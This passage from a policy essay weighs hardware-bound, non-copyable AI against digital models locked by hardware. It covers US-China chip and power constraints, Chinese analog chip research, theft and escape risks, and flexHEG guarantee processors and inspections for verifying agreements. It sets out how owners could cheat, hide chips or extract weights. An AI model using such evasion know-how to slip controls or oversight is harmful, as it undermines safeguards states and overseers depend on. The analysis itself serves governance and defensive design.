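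Anthropic's six-week delay gives a rough idea of what a leading developer will accept. By the same conversion, it is equivalent to a cost increase of about 14 to 30 percent. A developer willing to pay that much more might accept hardware-bound machines if teaching took 0.1 percent of the original training, but not if it took 1 percent. This comparison understates the disadvantage of hardware-bound AI, because Anthropic's delay happens once, while the owner of hardware-bound machines would have to teach all of them again for every new model.

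The conversion also leaves out the first training run. A developer without copies would lose the speed of data-parallel training. To keep up, it would probably train a digital model first and use it to teach the hardware-bound one. At least until the teaching was finished, it would own a copyable weight file and need the same protection against theft and escape as its rivals.

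## The United States and China: would a state choose analog machines?

If anyone adopted hardware-bound AI unilaterally, it might well be the United States or China. A state can buy machines that no company could sell at a profit, and it has more to fear from spies than a company does. Each country also has a shortage that analog chips could ease. The United States has most of the world's advanced AI chips but has trouble connecting them to the grid, while China has plenty of electricity and too few chips.

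### Power in America, chips in China

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, give figures that show how differently the two countries are placed:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| AI chip production, 2026 (United States = 100) | 100 | 1 to 2 |
| Electricity generation, 2024 (United States = 100) | 100 | nearly 250 |

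They conclude that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

American developers, by contrast, are short of electricity. An earlier CSIS analysis, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, called electricity the tightest limit on American computing and reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. By September 2026, PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, had less spare generating capacity than its target and had delayed an auction for backup supplies (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, the federal energy regulator rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

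But the shortage may be smaller than it looked. Utilities in PJM's area have lowered their demand forecasts for large users, so the backup purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Thomas's *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (2026) reports that more than 55 GW of new generation has already cleared PJM's review and is waiting for transmission lines and contracts with data centers. Thomas heads a group of power producers that would profit from those contracts.

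Still, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less, about $441 million. An operator would therefore have good reason to buy efficient analog chips if they let it open sooner with a smaller grid connection. But in the same model, 5 percent more revenue raises the center's value by about 8.5 percent. If losses work the same way, analog machines that earned a little over 3 percent less than digital ones would cancel the benefit of opening a year early. The gains were much larger in the earlier example of a power-limited operator, but they last only until the operator can get more power.

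China's shortage of chips got worse in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting roughly 30 percent of their computing power from data centers abroad. A new American rule prohibits those data centers from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a license, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. If Chinese companies lost all of this capacity, they would need 43 percent more computing power at home to replace it. But SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, is already running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the Ascend 910C had sold out by August and that domestic chips still can't fully replace Nvidia's H200.

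Smuggling has eased the shortage. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. But server makers have halted shipments to several Southeast Asian countries, so that supply may shrink too.

Beijing has also turned chips away because it wants companies to use domestic ones. Kok and colleagues report that it withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. This is good evidence that a state will sometimes accept less computing power without any promise from its rival. But China expects to gain a chip industry that American export controls can't cut off, and a state would need a comparable reward to choose hardware-bound AI.

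### What each state would want from an analog chip

A state short of electricity gains from a chip that does more work per watt, but a state short of chips, such as China, needs more work from each silicon wafer or a way to use wafers that can't be made into advanced digital chips. If an analog chip used a tenth of the electricity but did half as much work per wafer, replacing advanced digital chips with it would halve China's computing output.

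The same design could help if an older factory made it. Suppose China's advanced production lines yield 100 units of AI computing a year. If its older lines could supply three times as many wafers, and each wafer of analog chips did a fifth as much work, those lines would add 60 units. This assumes that the older lines have spare capacity, but SMIC's figure of 98 percent suggests that they may not. In that case, China would have to make fewer chips for cars or appliances.

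Analog chips also need a lot of wafers, about 200 for each copy of a trillion-weight model at the density of earlier phase-change chips.

Hardware-bound AI could give a chip-limited state another advantage. Hinton's machines would tolerate imprecise components, so a factory could use chips it would otherwise throw away. SMIC's production process has lower yields than the leading Taiwanese one, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. If 60 of every 100 chips passed inspection, and training each chip in place made 90 usable, the gain would be 50 percent. But chips can't do other work during training, and if training took up a third of their lives, the 90 chips would do no more work than the 60. The energy saving wouldn't help much either, since China isn't short of electricity.

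China has more time to develop a new kind of hardware. The AI Futures Project expects energy not to be a big obstacle for American developers in 2027 and 2028, but doubts that China can make large numbers of its own advanced chips before the early 2030s, or before the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces its controls.

### What Chinese researchers have built

#### Solving equations with resistive memory

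In October 2025, a team at Peking University led by Sun Zhong published work on an analog chip that solves matrix equations (sets of linked equations with many unknowns). The chip stores the numbers as resistances in a memory array. TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Developed a Novel Chip, Crossing a Century-Old Hurdle* reports that the chip improved the precision of analog computing by five orders of magnitude.

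The chip gets this precision by correcting a rough answer, as ENTECH Online's *Revolutionizing Matrix Solving* explains. Suppose the equation is 4 × *x* = 10, so the answer is 2.5. A rough analog circuit should multiply 10 by 0.25, but it is 8 percent too weak and multiplies by 0.23, which gives 2.3. A second, more precise circuit finds that 4 × 2.3 is 9.2, which is 0.8 too low. The rough circuit multiplies this 0.8 by 0.23 to get a correction of 0.184, which raises the answer to 2.484. Each further round removes 92 percent of the remaining error. The precise circuit can be analog too, because it splits each number into parts and processes them separately.

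Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) reports that, based on the team's benchmarks, its analog approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors at the same precision. The thousandfold figure depends on future improvements, but the team says its device already beats top GPUs on medium-sized equations. The researchers also used the device to detect wireless signals, and it performed about as well as digital processors.

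This chip is far from hardware-bound. The correction removes each device's peculiarities, whereas Hinton's machines would learn to depend on them. A second chip whose rough circuit was 8 percent too strong would therefore reach the same answer.

A startup, Anatrix, turned the research into a product design within about a year. Its AX100 chip solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and the company says factories can make it with mature production processes, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The chip uses about 80 milliwatts, according to RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026), so each solution takes at most about 8 billionths of a joule.

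Anatrix aims to speed up AI training with a second-order method, which uses both the slope of the error and how quickly that slope changes. This gives better updates to the weights but requires solving a matrix equation. In tests on two models, the method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92 and 56 percent. Those models had 2.93 and 2.72 million weights, so a 2-trillion-weight model would be about 700,000 times larger. The chip helps calculate the updates, and the resulting weights could still be stored as an ordinary file.

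The company has raised four rounds of funding in a year. Its backers include venture funds and the investment arm of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, so it has to please investors who want a chip that sells.

#### Using drift to model the brain

A second Peking University team, led by Yang Yuchao, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a phase-change chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain from noisy data. Yang's team found that the drift of phase-change memory, which designers usually treat as a fault, is predictable and adjustable within a certain period, and used it to do part of the calculation, as 晋 (2026) reported in *首款神经动力学芯片问世*.

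Each step takes 2.12 milliseconds. The chip reconstructed the brain's surface up to 478 times as fast as a GPU. In *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, Chik (2026) identifies the GPU as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The chip was about 4 to 36 times as fast as specialized accelerators. These figures are for one unusual task and don't show how the chip would run a language model.

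The chip is made with a 40-nanometer process, which is several generations old and would suit a state with limited access to advanced chips. Several national research programs also supported the project, according to *北大研发首款神经动力学芯片 比英伟达GPU提速478倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese games-news site 3DM.

Computing with drift resembles Hinton's idea of exploiting a device's quirks. But the team could use drift only because it is predictable, whereas Hinton's machines would exploit quirks that nobody had measured. The team also maps a network's weights onto the chip's conductance levels, so the chip can accept weights from elsewhere.

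#### A chip that learns

The Chinese device closest to hardware-bound AI is STELLAR, from Tsinghua University, which learns on the chip. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*, a review, reports that STELLAR's accuracy on new handwritten digits rose from 8.4 percent, about the level of guessing, to 92.3 percent. It used 35 times less energy than a system based on a digital accelerator. The learned settings suit the chip that learned them, but STELLAR stores them in grids of memory cells, so engineers could probably read them out and move them to another chip with some recalibration and retraining.

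#### Where the money goes

Analog research is still a sideline in both countries. China's largest technology companies have responded to the export controls mainly with custom digital chips, according to *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026). These chips can run existing models from ordinary weight files.

American companies are working on similar analog devices. Peddie (2026) reported in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that TetraMem had finished designing a 12-nanometer chip that stores up to 64 million weights in resistive memory. A trillion-weight model would need more than 15,000 of these chips. Like most of the Chinese chips, TetraMem's suits a state that wants cheaper or more efficient computing, and it keeps all the advantages of a weight file.

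### Would fear of theft be enough?

A state might still choose hardware-bound AI to keep its rival from stealing a model. This protection matters more the further behind the rival is, because the rival gains only the difference between the stolen model and its own best one. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at two to three months. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China is three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals both finished weights and the methods behind them.

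Suppose the gap is three months and a theft would close it completely. By the earlier estimate, if teaching each machine took 1 percent of the original training, the owner would lose the equivalent of four to eight months by using hardware-bound machines, which is more than it would lose from the theft. If teaching took only 0.1 percent, the loss would be two to four weeks, and hardware-bound AI would be worthwhile if the theft it prevented was more than about 15 to 30 percent likely.

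This calculation leaves out thieves outside the race, such as criminals, who might gain far more than three months. It also assumes that a weight file is all the rival needs. Hardware-bound AI would not protect training methods, which engineers remember and can take to a new employer.

#### Captured weapons

If a drone with hardware-bound AI crashed behind enemy lines, the enemy would have no file to load onto other drones. But it might have one working machine, which it could test for weaknesses or use to train other machines. Because every device would have learned slightly different settings, a trick that fooled the captured drone might not work as well on the others.

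A digital drone could get similar protection by encrypting its weights and erasing the key when someone opened it. Hardware-bound AI wouldn't need to detect the capture, so its protection would work even if the drone had lost power. A military would have to decide whether that extra reliability was worth losing the ability to copy the AI.

A military would lose a lot by giving up copyable AI. Suppose it has 1,000 drones and the enemy changes its camouflage. With copyable AI, engineers can train one model and send the update to every drone. If each hardware-bound drone needed two days of teaching and the military could teach 20 at a time, the same update would take 100 days. Replacements for drones lost in combat would need the same teaching equipment when demand for it was highest.

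Hardware-bound machines would also be harder to test. Graylin writes that an AI model can take more than 12 months to get American approval for national security work, and cites reports that the military planned its recent Iran operations with a 20-month-old model. One approval can cover every copy of a digital model, but each hardware-bound machine would have different weights, so testers might have to check every one.

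Slow approval weakens one argument for copyable AI, because a military that takes a year to approve a model can't make much use of instant updates. But the military could speed up its approvals later, while hardware-bound machines would stay slow to update for as long as they were in service.

#### Intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency has a better reason to consider hardware-bound AI. A model trained on intercepted messages or reports from spies could reveal some of them to anyone who obtained its weights. An employee could not copy a hardware-bound model onto a memory stick, which is a risk with a digital system even in a room with no outside connections. The agency might also need only one large machine, so it could afford to spend a lot on training that machine.

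But the training material would still be in a digital archive, and stealing that would usually be worse than stealing the model. The agency would also need a second hardware-bound machine as a backup, because a fire could destroy the first, and this would double the cost of teaching. This use seems possible for a few specialized machines, which would have little effect on the wider race or on the risk from copyable AI elsewhere.

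### Is there a finish line?

How much a state would lose by adopting hardware-bound AI alone also depends on whether a short lead could decide the rivalry.

AI Futures Project expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, with a crucial period in 2027 and 2028. It argues that small differences in computing power could then determine which country dominates the future. In its most extreme case, these systems speed up progress 25-fold, so a three-month lead would be worth about six years of progress at the ordinary pace.

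Graylin disputes that the race has a finish line. He points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months while export controls tightened. He also argues that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if it was willing to use an untested system in an all-out attack, and that its rival would retaliate.

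Graylin's evidence is strong for the products on sale today, where leads are short and change hands often. It is weaker for AI that improves itself, because past leads came from human researchers working at human speed. Self-improving AI is harder to dismiss now that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A government could be wary of hardware-bound AI without being convinced by AI Futures Project, since even a modest chance of losing everything would outweigh the protection such AI offers.

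If the United States switched to hardware-bound machines, it could keep its overall lead over China in computing power, but its leading developer could fall behind. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about five times as much advanced computing power as China. If the switch divided American computing power by 2.1, as in the earlier case with 1 percent teaching, the country would still have about 2.4 times as much. But American computing power is split among rival companies. The project expects the leading American developer to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's total, compared with 10 percent for a single Chinese national effort. Dividing that developer's share by 2.1 leaves 7 to 9.5 percent, which is less than the Chinese effort would have.

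If the race has no finish line, falling behind would be less dangerous, but copying could matter even more. In Graylin's view, countries compete mainly over how widely people use their AI. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have made more than 180,000 other models from them. Nobody could download a hardware-bound model, so a state that widely adopted such models would give up the main way China is gaining users.

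Graylin compares the commercial rivalry to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. He compares the security rivalry to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat but can punish the other's cheating later. In both games, hardware-bound AI would be a poor choice for a state acting alone, but cooperation is possible if each side can see what the other is doing. Checking would be difficult, because a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the machines inside can copy their weights.

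## An agreement enforced in hardware

Subsidies for hardware-bound AI would do little for safety if rivals could still build copyable AI. In the race model, any team that went back to copying immediately regained its full advantage. An agreement would therefore have to restrict large copyable systems, and each side would need a way to verify that the other had given them up.

### Why each side might cheat

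Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an AI agreement between two powers. Each can comply or secretly cheat. If one catches the other cheating, it stops complying too, and they race. The model has four inputs:

- Each side values the agreement at 1 while both comply.
- Each side values winning the race at *W*. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable.
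- A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which they put at 10 percent or more. A catastrophe and a rival's victory are both worth 0.
- If there is no catastrophe, the first to cheat wins with probability *p*. The longer the cheating goes unnoticed, the higher *p* is.

The first cheater can expect *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and the other side can expect *W* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*). The table uses *W* = 1.5, *d* = 10 percent, and *p* = 90 percent if detection is slow or 60 percent if it is fast. If both sides cheat from the start, the table gives them equal chances.

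| | Slow detection: payoffs to A and B | Fast detection: payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Only A cheats | 1.22 and 0.14 | 0.81 and 0.54 |
| Only B cheats | 0.14 and 1.22 | 0.54 and 0.81 |
| Both cheat | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.68 and 0.68 |

With slow detection, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.68, although both would prefer the agreement. With fast detection, a side that expects its rival to comply should comply too, because it gets 1 by complying and 0.81 by cheating. But a side that expects its rival to cheat should still cheat, because it gets 0.68 by cheating and 0.54 by complying. Suspicion alone can therefore start a race, a danger that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

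With these values, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74 percent. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit would fall to 56 percent. The model probably understates the appeal of cheating, because states would usually prefer a rival's victory to a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5, cheating under fast detection would be worth 0.99, almost as much as complying. A country that was already ahead might never sign. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it could expect 1.08 from racing, so its rival would have to offer it something extra.

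### What a guarantee processor could check

The most detailed proposal for checking such an agreement is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key. It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a large training job without a license. The owner alone could set the rules, or every change could require approval from a group of states.

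The signed records could prove a claim without revealing how a model works. Suppose three groups of chips did 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Their guarantee processors could add up these counts and certify that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without giving the exact total. An owner could also show that a data center had not trained a forbidden model, by showing that permitted work accounted for all of its capacity.

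The most useful rule for an agreement about copying is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The guarantee processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, and only specified devices could decrypt them. A digital model could then run only on, say, 1,000 approved machines.

#### Protection against the owner

The owner has physical access to the chips and may be a state. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if the owner fears being caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. An agreement needs the stronger kind to restrain an owner who decides to cheat openly.

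IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with tamper-responsive enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken the four products with the highest US security rating, but Petrie and Aarne don't know whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a tamper-resistant module for a high-performance AI chip as a goal for future research.

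Inspections work much better against large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 new devices. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent. A large forbidden training run would need many altered devices, but one might be enough to extract a model's weights.

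#### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into their designs. The new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate and finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

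Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that there are no active flexHEG projects, although a few startups are working on tamper protection. Even with plenty of money and help from chip makers, it forecasts wide use of the most secure versions only between 2033 and 2038. Simpler enclosures added to existing machines, combined with inspections, might be possible between 2030 and 2034.

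### What inspectors would have to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. The table shows how those measures and flexHEG would apply to a ban on large copyable systems.

| What inspectors must check | What current proposals offer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New digital chips | Tracking from the factory to a monitored data center | Theft during transport |
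| Existing digital chips | Registers, satellite images, power monitoring, informants | Small hidden sites |
| Training runs | On-site inspectors, signed records, repeats of declared runs | Runs on hidden chips |
| Copies in use | Licenses and records of each chip's work | Copies on hidden or exempt chips |
| Stored weights | Encryption of models trained on flexHEG chips | Existing files and downloadable models |
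| Hardware-bound machines | No specific measure | Proof that the owner can't copy them |

New digital chips would be the easiest to track, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Analog chips would be harder to track, because many more factories could make them with older processes. Since some analog chips can run copied weights, inspectors would have to watch those factories too.

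#### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of all the chips. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of enforcement.

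A ban on copying would run into this problem sooner than a limit on training. A hidden 5 MW site would be poorly suited to training a leading model, but it could run about 300,000 coding agents at the rate Artificial Analysis measured. Some proposals avoid this problem by allowing copies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one that would prohibit large-scale training but permit inference on existing models.

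#### Files and downloads

Stored weights are the hardest part. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The drive uses no power in storage, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

None of the categories in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison covers stored weights or machines that can't copy what they have learned. But one of the eight proposals, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has an appendix on "device-model mating", which ties an encrypted model to hardware. According to Petrie and colleagues, an American export rule from January 2025 would have required some foreign data centers to allow access to the weights of controlled models only through a narrow interface. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The Chip Security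 Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would instead require exported chips to verify their location.

No agreement could recall the models that people have already downloaded, so a ban could protect only against copyable systems more capable than the best of them, which are not far behind the leading public models. People could also keep improving the downloaded models on chips the agreement doesn't cover. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and they consider it infeasible to control all older hardware.

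#### Machines that only look hardware-bound

Inspectors would also have to confirm that a permitted machine was hardware-bound. An owner might hide measuring points that make copying easier, or keep the digital model that taught the machine. FlexHEG counts digital operations, but an analog machine learns through currents or light, so FlexHEG would need changes to help inspectors. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for computing in data centers after about five years of serious effort, but an agreement that relied on analog machines would probably take longer.

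### Locking digital weights instead

A simpler way to control deployment than hardware-bound AI may be to keep digital chips but make the weights useless on unapproved chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes part of such a system, in which data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip and the chip runs only code with an authorized signature.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of tiny circuits to each chip. Each circuit would control an essential operation and stop it when the license ran out. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could license a chip to run only specific weights.

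Haryanto and Lomempow (2025), in *Cognitive Silicon*, combine a lock of this kind with something closer to mortal computation. In their hypothetical design for about 2035, each machine has an identity key that nobody can clone, as well as knowledge from its own physical experience that doesn't transfer cleanly to another machine. They hope these limits would help keep the machine aligned with human intentions.

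The key is the more practical half of this idea. Engineers can already derive secret keys from small differences between manufactured components. If they derive the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, breaking the enclosure open changes those properties and destroys the key. Hinton's machines would use such differences to store everything they learn, whereas a locked digital machine uses them only to decrypt a file. Once decrypted, the file works the same way on every approved machine, so the developer can still use weight sharing.

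#### Cost and energy

Locks would cost much less than giving up copying. Petrie and Aarne suggest flexHEG should add no more than 1 or 2 percent to costs in typical use, or 5 percent if regulations require it. Hardware-bound machines would add about 10 percent, even with very fast teaching.

Hardware-bound machines could use less energy, while a lock would slightly increase energy use. This difference would decide the choice between them mainly for an operator who can't get more power.

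#### A determined owner

An owner willing to break the rules would find hardware-bound AI harder to copy than digital AI on a locked device. Weights extracted from one locked device would run on any suitable chip, but an owner who took apart a hardware-bound machine would still have to adapt or teach every further copy. This difference could shrink as engineers found cheaper ways to copy analog machines.

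A hardware lock restrains a model's owner only if someone else controls part of it. Two states could require signatures from both of them before a model is moved to a new device, whereas an ordinary encrypted model doesn't need a second party's approval. They would also have to train the model on locked chips from the start, because otherwise the owner could keep an unencrypted copy made before the lock was applied.

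#### Ease of agreement

States would probably find locks easier to accept than hardware-bound AI. With locks, they could keep using digital chips and their usual training methods, and could loosen the rules later if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared. Hardware-bound AI would require a large investment in unproven machines, which a state would have to replace if it changed its mind.

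### Would an agreement make hardware-bound AI unnecessary?

States that could verify a ban on copyable AI would have little need for one. They would know where the important chips were and what those chips were doing, so they could directly limit whatever worried them. For example, they could slow progress by capping the computing power used in each training run, or control the number of copies by licensing a fixed number of machines.

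Limiting how many chips can work together could make digital chips learn as slowly as hardware-bound machines. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a limit, called a maximum cluster size. With a limit of 512 GPUs, for example, training a model like Grok 4 would take decades instead of months. The guarantee processors would also have to block slower connections between clusters, because systems like Agora can train a model over the internet.

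Hardware-bound AI might still help by reducing what countries give up to keep an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more political support for an agreement that lets permitted work continue. Suppose that, in Aarne and Petrie's model, a strict ban deprived a country of so many useful services that complying was worth only 0.7 instead of 1. Cheating would be worth 0.81 even with fast detection, so the ban would fail. If efficient hardware-bound machines replaced enough of those services to raise the value of complying to 0.9, the ban could hold.

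But locked digital chips could provide the same services, probably at a lower cost. If they raised the value of complying to 0.95, states would have no reason to choose hardware-bound machines. The argument is strongest for countries that are short of electricity or expect their rivals to break any lock.

Hardware-bound machines would also make it harder to abandon an agreement suddenly. A state with monitored digital chips could expel inspectors and put its whole fleet to forbidden uses at once. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, a state that found a flaw in their software might unlock its own fleet while its rival's remained restricted. A state with only hardware-bound machines would first need a new fleet of digital chips, and its rivals would probably notice. In the model, this delay would bring the first cheater's chance of winning closer to 50 percent.

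To get this benefit, both sides would have to destroy their large stocks of digital AI chips or make them unusable. They might agree to that if a disaster convinced them that no lock was good enough. Otherwise they would be more likely to choose locks and limits on digital chips, which cost less and are easier to reverse.
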